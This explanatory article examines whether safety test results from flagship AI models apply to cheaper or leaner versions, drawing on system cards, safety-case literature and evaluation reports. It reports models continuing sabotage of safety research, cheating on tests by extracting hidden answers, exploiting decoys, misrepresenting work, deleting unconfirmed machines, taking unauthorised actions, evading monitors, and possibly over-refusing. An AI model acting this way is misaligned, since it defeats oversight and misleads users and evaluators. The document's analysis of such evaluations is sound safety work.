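# Does safety evidence from flagship AI deployments carry over to leaner versions?

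## What counts as safety evidence, and what makes a version leaner?

AI companies test new models for safety before release, and many publish the results in a system card, a report on what a model can do, how it behaves and what protections surround it. They gather most of this evidence on the flagship, meaning their strongest model running with their own software, filters and monitoring staff. Many customers use a leaner version, which may be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, or the same model with fewer protections around it. Whether the flagship's results apply to a leaner version depends on what the tests measured and how that version differs from the flagship.

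Suppose a clinic wants an assistant to answer patients' messages overnight. It buys a small model because it is cheap and runs on a computer in the back office. Every safety figure in the vendor's brochure comes from the flagship's system card. Those figures describe a large model deployed with filters that could stop an answer midway and a team that read the alerts. The clinic's model has different weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's answers). The clinic runs it with some simple software of its own and no filter, and a receptionist looks through the log on Monday morning.

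Real product families are less clear-cut, because a leaner version may have its own results on some measures but not others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, Sol scored 60.5 out of 100, Terra 57.7 and Luna 55.7. A clinic that bought Luna could use Luna's own score. But OpenAI forecast only Sol's rate of disallowed answers in real use, so the clinic would have to rely on that forecast for Luna.

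### The safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. Regulators set the goal, and operators had to show how they had met it.

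*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is a record that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. For the clinic, a claim might be that the assistant never tells a patient to change the dose of a prescribed medicine. The evidence might be a test in which the flagship declined to do so all 300 times. The argument would be that the test messages resemble what patients write and that the clinic runs what the vendor tested. When the clinic buys a leaner version, the evidence is still true, but the argument fails because the clinic no longer runs what the vendor tested.

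Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add a fourth component, scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument is valid. Their illustrative scope includes the size of the model, how users access it, and an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. It also allows for a year of improvement through better prompting and software and some further training, after which the developer must prepare a new case. Because this allowance is for a system that grows stronger, a vendor that drops the flagging assistant or the member of staff is immediately outside the scope. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, because a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

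In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI companies use only part of the safety-case method, arguing mostly from tests at the point of deployment. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing only one step among many. An engineer who knows why a wing holds can calculate how much load a thinner wing will bear, but nobody can yet do the same for a neural network. If a leaner version has different weights, the flagship's test results therefore give very little basis for predicting how it will behave.

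### Four kinds of evidence

Capability evidence comes from testing whether a model can do dangerous tasks. OpenAI reports, for example, that Sol and Terra could find software vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without human help. This is mainly evidence about the weights, but the results also depend on how well testers chose the tools and instructions meant to bring out the model's best performance. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from the country's AI safety institute, says that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

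Behaviour evidence concerns how a model acts, for instance whether it refuses a harmful request or stays within its instructions. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models on disallowed content with the system-level safeguards switched off, so the scores reflect the weights alone and would apply equally to a customer who had no filters. Other behaviour depends partly on the software around the model. In earlier releases OpenAI used extra cautionary prompts to keep its coding models from overwriting users' files, but for GPT-5.6 it trained the caution into the models instead. A user might see no difference, but a deployer (a business that uses a vendor's model for its own customers or staff) who wrote new prompts would have lost the protection in the earlier models and might keep it in the later ones.

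Safeguard evidence comes from tests of protections outside the model's weights. OpenAI runs Sol and Terra with activation classifiers, detectors that monitor a model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer before it is finished. OpenAI's description of these classifiers does not mention Luna. To test its safeguards, the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's protections across many requests. The results are evidence about the safeguard software, and for activation classifiers they are also tied to one set of weights, because a detector tuned to one model's internal activity may not work on another.

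A patient who gets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model's own behaviour or from a safeguard. Lee and colleagues distinguish the two by what produced the refusal. If it was the model's training, the claim is about the model, but if it was a wrapper or filter, the claim is about a control that somebody has to keep in place.

Operating evidence is the record of real use, together with the people and procedures that monitor it and respond. While OpenAI's staff were using Sol, the company's monitoring system flagged a case where a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, picked three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. That record is partly about the weights, but it exists because OpenAI monitored its traffic, and it reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Singapore AISI similarly says that the risk following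 any worrying discovery depends largely on the processes for identifying and responding to it. *Safety cases at AISI*, a research plan from Britain's AI Security Institute, also counts facts about the deployment context and the company's organisation as evidence.

OpenAI's forecast for Sol mixes different kinds of evidence. The company took past ChatGPT conversations with an older model, GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. It estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. The replies show how Sol behaves, but the rate also depends on who uses ChatGPT and what they ask for, so it would be different for a clinic's patients.

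These kinds of evidence support different arguments. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four types. An inability argument, that the system could not cause a catastrophe, rests mainly on capability evidence. A control argument, that it could not cause one given the measures around it, rests mainly on safeguard evidence. A trustworthiness argument, that it could cause one but behaves well, rests mainly on behaviour evidence. The fourth type relies on the word of credible AI advisors. Developers rely less on inability arguments as systems grow more powerful. OpenAI already treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so its case in those fields rests on safeguards and behaviour. Safeguards are also the easiest part of the package to leave out of a cheap product.

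### How a version becomes leaner

Habli and colleagues describe AI systems as combinations of models, conventional software, hardware and human operators. A vendor or deployer can cut back on any of these, and often on several at once.

One kind of leaner version is a **separately trained small model**, which has fewer weights and which the vendor sells alongside the large one. The two may share training data, methods and a family name, but none of the small model's weights come from the large one, so its abilities and behavior can differ.

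The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines **distillation** as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An engineer collects a large set of prompts, records the teacher's answers, and trains the student to produce the same ones. The training data includes only the teacher's answers to those prompts, so if every prompt is a mathematics problem, it may contain no refusals.

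**Quantisation** shrinks a model by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16. An engineer picks a step size for a block of weights, divides each weight by it and stores the result rounded to the nearest whole number. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 is stored as 2 and used as 0.2. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 35. Rounding changes almost every weight slightly, and an engineer cannot tell from the rounding errors alone which of the model's answers will change.

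**Pruning** removes weights, or whole layers, that seem to contribute little. Engineers often retrain the model briefly afterwards to repair the damage. They may choose what to remove by measuring the effect of each removal on sample text, so the choice of sample matters. If the sample consists of encyclopaedia articles, a part of the network that is active only for dangerous requests will seem to contribute little.

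A version can be leaner because it has a **cut-down scaffold**. The scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent: its prompts, tools, memory, permission checks and retry loops. Shorter prompts and fewer steps save money on every request, but they can also remove a protection unintentionally. For example, OpenAI trains its models to follow a policy on when to ask the user before a risky action, but it supplies the policy as text alongside the request, and developers can add their own. A deployer who shortens this text may remove the instruction to ask first.

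**Fewer filters.** One common filter is a guard model, a second language model that checks the user's message, and sometimes the answer, for unsafe content. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guard models have between 1 and 9 billion weights and need a graphics processor to work at a usable speed, because a verdict can take seconds on an ordinary processor. A clinic's guard could easily be larger than the model it guards, so a small deployer might leave it out. The paper proposes distilling a smaller guard from Llama Guard 3, an existing guard model. A small deployer could run this smaller guard, but it is itself a leaner version and needs its own safety evidence.

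A version can be leaner because it has **fewer staff** behind it, even if the code is the same. OpenAI says that when someone reports a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, fixes the weakness and tests again. A deployer that runs a model on its own computers has to find people to do that work or go without it.

### The carry-over test

Safety evidence from a flagship carries over to a leaner version if nothing the evidence depends on has changed, or if someone can show that the changes don't weaken the claim it supports.

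To apply the first half, a buyer needs to know what the evidence depends on, which is determined by how the vendor ran the test. Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators record the system version, the environment, the task, the method used to draw out the model's abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that link the result to a real risk. A product name is not enough, because it can refer to more than one version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes new releases of Sol and Luna, while users of its coding tool Codex were still on the July versions under the same names. Older industries routinely state what their safety evidence depends on. Guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* has engineers argue for the safety of System A given that System B is in a certain configuration, and a model and its filter could be treated the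 same way.

The second half allows several kinds of proof, which differ in strength. In a few cases, logic is enough. An assistant with no network access, for example, cannot send patient records over a network. The usual method is to measure both versions on the same test, with a limit set beforehand on how much worse the leaner one may do. Analogy is the weakest kind. Lee and colleagues give the example of a new diagnostic tool that differs only in its interface from one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and they warn that such reasoning becomes less reliable as systems diverge in architecture or context. The clinic's brochure relies on this kind of analogy, but far more than the interface has changed.

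A claim that a small model is "no worse" than the flagship also needs evidence that somebody has found the flagship acceptable. If the flagship isn't fit for a clinic, a small model that matches it isn't either. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies related to safety cases and found that writers who claimed one system was no worse than another frequently didn't state whether anyone had established that the other was safe.

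The claim about medicines shows how the test works. Suppose the vendor sent the flagship 300 messages from patients asking for advice on whether to change a dose, with the filters off and the vendor's standard prompt in place, and the model never gave any. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, it would get through all 300 messages without a failure only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the vendor can say with some confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent for messages like these.

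That result depends on the weights, the prompt and the choice of messages, but not on filters or staff, because the test involved neither. A clinic that runs the flagship without a filter can therefore rely on the result if it keeps the same prompt. If the vendor quantises the model, the weights change, and somebody has to show that the change did no harm. The simplest way is to send the same 300 messages to the compressed model, which takes little work and gives the clinic direct evidence about that model. Repeating the test is not an option when the original took a team of experts several months.

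If the vendor had left its filters on, the same clean record would be much weaker evidence for the clinic. The model might have declined every time, or it might have given bad advice that the filter caught, and the clinic could not tell which from the score alone. Even a clinic that runs exactly the system the vendor tested still has to check whether its environment matches the test's. If the 300 messages were in English and half of the clinic's patients write in Polish, the result does not carry over until someone has tried the system in Polish.

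## Which safety tests do AI companies repeat for a cheaper model?

A vendor can remove much of the doubt about a cheaper model by rerunning the flagship's tests on it. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI published separate scores for Sol, Terra and Luna on many of its tests. It had more reason than usual to do so, because no smaller model in an OpenAI family had received a High rating for dangerous capabilities before. High is the second-highest level on the company's risk scale, below Critical.

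### What OpenAI repeated for GPT-5.6

The table sorts the main published tests by the models they covered.

| Models tested | Tests |
|---|---|
| Sol, Terra and Luna | Disallowed requests in text and images; refusal of dangerous biology questions; prompt injection; health questions; simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm; avoiding overwriting a user's work; asking before risky actions; hacking exercises |
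| Sol and Terra | Control of written reasoning |
| Sol only | Deployment simulation; monitorability; reasoning about being graded; long searches for flaws in hardened software; evaluations by SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research |

Most of the tests that OpenAI ran on all three models use a fixed set of prompts or tasks, so repeating them on another model probably takes little more than computing time. In a prompt-injection test, for example, testers hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a search result, and check whether it obeys them instead of the user. The testers can reuse the same hidden instructions on any number of models.

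The tests in the bottom row take more work. Deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with the new model, produced the forecast of disallowed replies and an estimate of how often Sol would misbehave as a coding agent inside the company. OpenAI said it was still expanding its use of the method.

Monitorability is how well a second model can detect misconduct by reading the first model's written reasoning. On average, Sol and GPT-5.5 scored about the same. A deployer who plans to supervise Luna this way has no such figure for it. Sol's figure may be a poor guide, because OpenAI found that monitors generally do better when a model writes more reasoning, and a deployer who wants to save money will probably have Luna write less.

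Outside evaluators tested how Sol behaves when it works alone. OpenAI reports that UK AISI placed Sol in the middle of tasks where sabotage of AI safety research had already begun, and that Sol actively continued the sabotage about 1 per cent of the time. METR, which measures how long a software task a model can finish on its own, detected so much cheating that it did not consider its measurement of Sol robust. Apollo Research, which tests for deception and scheming, found no evidence of a substantially higher risk than in earlier models. The card has no comparable results for Terra or Luna. It includes results on how Luna handles disallowed questions, but none on how often Luna cheats when a task is too hard.

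### How the three models compared

The scores below give the share of safe or successful outcomes, so higher is better.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk biology questions | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| Biology questions with both good and bad uses | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Requests for help with violent wrongdoing | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Requests for gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
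| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Prompt injection through search and function calls | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Avoiding overwriting a user's work | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Finishing the task without overwriting | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

OpenAI tested refusals in eight categories of disallowed text requests, and the cheaper models did well. Terra scored higher than Sol in seven categories, and Luna scored higher than Sol in six. Neither scored higher than Sol on gore.

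Most of these gaps are too small to rank the models. The published extremism scores are all consistent with a test of 53 prompts, in which Sol would have failed two and Terra and Luna one each. The gore scores are consistent with a test of 65 prompts, in which Sol would have failed 19 and Luna 27. If two models were equally good, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in seven. The refusal scores do support the weaker claim that the cheaper models were not much worse on these questions.

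The self-harm result is harder to dismiss. In that test, a simulated user keeps pressing the model over a long conversation, and graders check every reply. About 14 per cent of Sol's replies broke the policy, compared with 5 per cent of Terra's and nearly 10 per cent of Luna's. A clinic that used Sol's figure to estimate Terra's would have been far off, though in this case too cautious.

Luna did clearly worse than Sol at protecting a user's work. The testers added a user's changes and data to the files, then checked whether the model could complete a coding task without overwriting them. Luna overwrote them 27 per cent of the time and Sol 17 per cent. OpenAI concluded that its larger models are generally better at doing complex tasks while avoiding conflicts with a user's changes. It also found that larger models tend to make fewer factual errors.

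One plausible explanation is that these tests demand different abilities. To refuse a request for a weapon, a model has to recognise the request and follow a rule from its training, which a small model may do as well as a large one. To avoid overwriting someone's changes, a model has to keep track of many files while solving a hard problem, so a less skilled model will make more mistakes. Prompt injection does not fit this explanation neatly, because Terra resisted the attacks better than Sol did.

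Greater skill can also make a model harder to supervise. The test of control over written reasoning gives a model a question and an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. Failure is the safer result, because a model that can control its reasoning might hide a plan from a monitor. OpenAI found that Sol followed the instruction in 1.3 per cent of cases where the reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), up from 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. Terra stayed at the low level of earlier models, so Sol's result would overstate the risk from Terra.

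Even on tests of dangerous knowledge, larger models did not always score higher. Terra scored highest of the three models, at 84.1 per cent, on a multiple-choice test about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the models. It suspects that the test has become too easy to tell strong models apart.

### What retesting found in August

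Even a model's own scores can go out of date within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) reports fresh tests of new releases of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. The new Luna went to everyone on the free tier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

On HealthBench Professional, the August Luna scored 44.1, down from 55.7 in July. Sol also fell, from 60.5 to 54.0, so the gap between the two models grew from about 5 points to about 10. Much of the fall may come from the reasoning effort used in the tests. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort available in the product, because most people use the model that way, and ran its dangerous capability tests at the highest. If it also ran the health tests at a low setting, the July and August results differ in test conditions as well as model weights. A clinic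 that quoted Luna's July score for the August release would overstate its score by more than 11 points.

Deployers can also save money by reducing reasoning effort, so safety scores need to include the effort level used in testing. If a vendor tests its flagship at full effort but sells a cheaper model at minimum effort, both the model and the effort level differ from what it tested.

The August tests of factual accuracy show that one tier may get only part of an improvement. OpenAI compared Sol and Luna with the model they replaced. Sol made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors on all three sets of prompts. Luna made over 60 per cent fewer on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30 per cent fewer on the other two sets. A clinic could not have worked out either of Luna's figures from Sol's.

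### What retesting found in GPT-6

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced Astra as the flagship. Nineteen days later, the company added a section on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Sol had been the flagship's name in July but was now the name of the mid-range model.

The new section includes a test that separates the tiers much more sharply than the July refusal scores do. OpenAI used attacker models to write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and ran them without the product's filters. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that was not used in training, to check that the models had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks. Each model's score is the percentage of attacks it resisted.

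| Subject of the attack | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe risk | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

For severe biological risk, the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) was 1.8 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for Luna, 15 times as high. The two models' confidence intervals are far apart.

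The same models had nearly equal scores on the biology refusal test, whose prompts came from a mix of synthetic data, real use and human attackers. On severe-risk questions, Astra and Sol both scored 0.998 and Luna scored 0.985. That gap is about 1 point, compared with 25 points under the jailbreaks. A near-tie on refusals is therefore weak evidence that a cheaper model will resist a determined attacker equally well. It may be enough for a clinic whose patients have no reason to attack the assistant, but not for a public website.

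The ordering has exceptions. Luna resisted cybersecurity attacks better than Sol, although OpenAI warned that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well. Luna was also far more robust than the previous generation's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted only 10.3 per cent of the severe biology attacks. That comparison favours the newer model because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier ones. Still, an old flagship is not necessarily safer than a new cheap model.

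Tests of how the models behave as agents produced an even less regular pattern. In one, a model could come across a message board where other AI agents seemed to be posting. GPT-6 Sol took a specified unauthorised action in 11 per cent of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra and Luna never did. A vendor that tested only its largest and smallest models, and assumed that those in between would behave similarly, would have missed the problem.

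OpenAI also ran newer tests on the GPT-5.6 models. In one, the testers planted a decoy in difficult hacking exercises and recorded whether a model tried to exploit it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the old flagship, tried in 59.6 per cent of cases, three times the rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, at 19.7 per cent. None of the GPT-6 models tried to exploit the decoy.

Improvements from one generation to the next also varied by tier. In coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so a little over three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. When OpenAI tested replies to users under 18, GPT-6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, and GPT-6 Luna scored higher than GPT-5.6 Luna in five. Luna's self-harm score fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. The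 drop is worth checking in the next round, and testing only Sol would not have revealed it.

### Which tests the cheapest model still misses

For GPT-6, OpenAI reported repeating some of the flagship Astra's tests on Sol, the next tier down, but not on Luna. It ran a deployment simulation for GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 of its own coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 42 cases of serious misbehaviour, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested whether GPT-6 Sol could evade the company's monitors, and the model had some success avoiding the level of alert that pages the security team. The section on Sol and Luna reports no evaluations by outside organisations, although several had examined Astra.

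Later cards continued to retest the cheaper models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), updated on 7 October, 15 days after the models' first tests appeared, has new sections on under-18 protections, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health and deception. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6.1 Terra later that month, covers similar ground and includes the decoy test. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered the new flagship and the cheaper Sol together.

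Publishing a cheaper model's results as an addition to the flagship's card saves repetition, but it also makes it easier to attribute a score to the wrong model. The September section on GPT-6 Sol and Luna repeatedly refers readers to the main text for descriptions of the tests, and the scores in the main text are Astra's. A deployer that copies a figure from the card into its own safety case has to check which model produced it.

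Companies also differ in how much they publish about any model, including the flagship. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, called OpenAI's card a light read by his standards. The card lacked many things that appear in those of Anthropic, a rival company. Some of the gaps in Luna's record may therefore come from OpenAI's general approach to publishing and have little to do with Luna's price.

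### The reasons for testing less

OpenAI gives different reasons for omitting different tests, and only some of them concern risk. It did not test GPT-6 Luna for the Critical level of biological capability because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the lower level, High. That reason holds only if a weaker score on one test rules out success on a harder one. OpenAI also left Luna out of its testing for control of written reasoning, and wrote only that this was in line with its previous system cards, which gives a buyer no information about how Luna would have performed.

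Similar training is another possible reason to skip tests on a cheaper model. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained the two with methods similar to Astra's, and that this brought Astra's advances in alignment to cheaper models. OpenAI did not offer this as a reason to skip tests, but a buyer could easily read it that way. Luna failed the jailbreak tests far more often than Astra, so similar training is little guarantee of similar safety.

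The computing and expert time that testing requires probably matter too. For Astra, one part of the automated search for jailbreaks took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and OpenAI didn't count the computing used by the attacking models. Outside experts have limited time, and they can reasonably spend it on the model most likely to do something new and dangerous. If a vendor can investigate only one model in depth, the flagship is usually the right choice.

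Cost is a much weaker excuse for skipping a test that already exists as a set of prompts and an automatic grader. Companies also have to weigh the cost against the number of people who use the cheaper model. Free users got Luna in August with no limit on text chats, so even a small rise in its rate of disallowed answers would affect a great many conversations.

Repeated tests will often produce unsurprising results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that much of a system card looks exactly as one would expect but has to be there in case something goes wrong. A vendor that wants to save money will find it hard to know beforehand which results will be unsurprising, but OpenAI's scores offer some guidance. Its models differed little on plain refusals and a great deal on jailbreaks, long conversations about self-harm and the protection of users' files, so a vendor with a small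 budget for testing its cheapest model would learn most by starting with those three areas.

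## If the flagship lacks a dangerous ability, does the smaller model lack it too?

Some tests for dangerous abilities take days of computing and a lot of expert time, so vendors often run them only on the flagship. If the flagship stays below the threshold for concern, the vendor has a capability rule-out. It may then argue that a smaller, weaker model must also be below the threshold, and apply the rule-out to that model without testing it.

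### The argument and its published uses

The argument has three steps:

1. The vendor tested the flagship hard for a dangerous ability, and it stayed below the threshold.
2. The smaller model scores lower than the flagship on proxy tests, which are cheaper tests of related skills.
3. Therefore the smaller model is below the threshold too.

OpenAI and Google have both used this argument, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a version of it.

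OpenAI used this argument for GPT-5.6. To reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, a model would have to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI tested Sol with VulnLMP, which has a model search widely used software, including web browsers, for flaws it can exploit. Sol could follow many lines of investigation at once, and some of its campaigns lasted several days. A crash counted only as a lead until Sol produced evidence that an independent checking system could confirm. Sol found credible flaws in well-protected programs and in some cases gained partial control over them, but it never produced a complete working exploit.

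OpenAI reports no VulnLMP results for Terra or Luna. It extended Sol's rule-out to them because they are smaller and scored lower on proxy tests. One of these tests is its capture-the-flag set, 63 hacking puzzles in which a model has to retrieve hidden text. Sol scored 96.7 per cent, Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) makes the same argument in a few lines. The flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached any of the company's danger thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", so the company relied on Pro's results.

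Those results appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In cybersecurity, Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set, but solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. This is good evidence of a limit, but not proof, because a model that could solve one in five such challenges would still fail all 13 about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³). Pro had also reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, which the company sets below the critical level as an early warning.

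The closer a flagship is to the threshold, the more accurate the proxy tests need to be. Suppose the threshold is 60 on a scale of 100. If the flagship is at 20, the proxies would have to be badly wrong for the smaller model to reach 60, but if the flagship is at 58, they would only have to be slightly wrong.

### Do the cheaper tests track the dangerous skill?

OpenAI designed VulnLMP to test skills that capture-the-flag puzzles measure poorly, such as choosing a promising place to attack and discarding misleading crashes. Sol's main weakness in VulnLMP was judging which leads deserved more work, and this weakness kept it below Critical. Because the puzzles measure that skill poorly, a model that scores lower on them than Sol could in principle have better judgement.

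The smaller model probably lacks it too, because Sol, Terra and Luna ranked in the same order on ExploitGym, a different kind of test. ExploitGym gives a model 869 known vulnerabilities, each with an input that already triggers the bug, and the model has to turn them into working exploits, with no credit for partial progress. Sol did best, Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4. As a smaller model trails on more kinds of tests, it becomes less likely to be ahead on one it hasn't taken.

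Later evidence also supports ruling out the dangerous ability in Sol itself. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With the models' cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke through in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

The models' ranking is less consistent in biology. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol did best on three of the four tests for the High level, and Terra did best on the fourth. The older GPT-5.5 beat all three on two of these tests, which OpenAI thinks may be noise. If so, those two tests are too noisy to establish that one strong model is weaker than another.

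The proxies may also measure the wrong part of biology. OpenAI skipped the Critical tests for GPT-6 Luna because the model scored low on the High tests. In the GPT-5.6 card, the High tests are mostly about finding faults in laboratory procedures, while the Critical tests require a model to predict how proteins will behave or to design DNA. A model could therefore do poorly on the High tests and still do well on the Critical ones. Google DeepMind found that related biology skills can improve separately. Gemini 3 Pro made significant gains on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory biology questions, but not on a test of virology troubleshooting.

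Google DeepMind treats multiple-choice questions on these subjects as tests of knowledge that a model would need to help an attacker, but that would not be enough by itself. A model that knows almost none of the answers is unlikely to be much help in building a weapon. But a model can score lower than the flagship and still know most of the answers, and then ruling out the dangerous ability depends entirely on the comparison with the flagship.

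### Did testers push both models equally hard?

OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what its models can do, since a model may fail a test only because of the testers' methods. If testers underestimated the flagship and wrongly concluded that it lacks a dangerous ability, that conclusion is no evidence that the smaller model lacks it.

Sol cheated on some software tasks, which made it hard for METR (2026) to measure its ability. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it added code to its draft submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts. Counting them as failures could understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, while counting them as successes could overstate it. METR judged from other evidence that Sol would not enable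 fully automated AI research. A vendor could extend that judgement to a smaller model, but it would be relying on expert opinion without a reliable measurement to support it.

Tests can also underestimate the smaller model. Suppose engineers spend weeks tuning agent software for the flagship, then run the smaller model with the same prompts. Part of the gap between their scores would come from the tuning, and an attacker who adapted the software to the smaller model could close some of that gap.

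A small model can also give an attacker a better chance of success for the same money, even if it succeeds less often per attempt. Suppose the flagship completes a hacking task in 10 per cent of attempts, and a small model completes it in 6 per cent at half the cost per attempt. A budget that covers ten attempts with the flagship covers twenty with the small model. If the attempts are independent, the flagship succeeds at least once 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and the small model 71 per cent (1 − 0.94²⁰). The attacker has to be able to recognise a success, which is often easy in hacking because the exploit either works or it doesn't. Extra attempts don't help if the model cannot do the task at all. So a vendor that rules out a dangerous ability has to say whether the flagship never succeeded or succeeded too rarely to matter, and in the second case it should compare models at equal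 cost.

### Special training, tools and fine-tuning

Size is a poor guide to ability when a model has had special training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it is a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra and scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives 42.4 per cent for Astra. The test settings may have differed, but a gain of about six points is plausible for extra training on the skill being measured. A vendor that gave a small model similar training could no longer assume that its general-purpose flagship was the more dangerous of the two.

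Special training doesn't always make up for a weaker starting point. GPT-5.6 Cyber, the previous security model, scored 32.1 per cent, about ten points below the untuned Astra. A vendor cannot tell in advance whether the training will outweigh the weaker start, so it has to test the specialised model. OpenAI did this for its life sciences model, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has separate sections on virology troubleshooting, protein function and how coronaviruses enter cells.

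Newer small models can also be more capable than older large ones. Luna beat GPT-5.4 on the hacking puzzles, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Flash significantly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the previous generation. A vendor therefore has to show that the small model is weaker than the particular flagship it tested, not just that it belongs to a cheaper tier.

Tools can change the ranking too. A small model that can run code, search scientific papers and call a protein-design program may accomplish more in biology than a flagship that can only answer questions. If the deployer adds tools that the tests did not include, the comparison no longer applies to the product.

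Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can raise a model's ability after release. Anyone who has the weights can do it, and it costs less on a small model because there are fewer weights to update. To rule out a dangerous ability in a model that customers can download, the vendor therefore has to test the model after fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, as an attacker might. If the vendor keeps the weights on its own servers, it can refuse to train on dangerous material, but ruling out the ability then depends on that refusal as well as on the model.

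### How the argument changed across Google's Flash models

Google DeepMind has continued to rule out dangerous abilities in its cheaper models based on evidence from its flagships, as the cheaper models have improved. Five more cards followed in 2026: *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The table gives the company's reason for placing each model below its critical levels.

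| Model | Card published | Reason | New tests for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | Less capable than 3 Pro | None reported |
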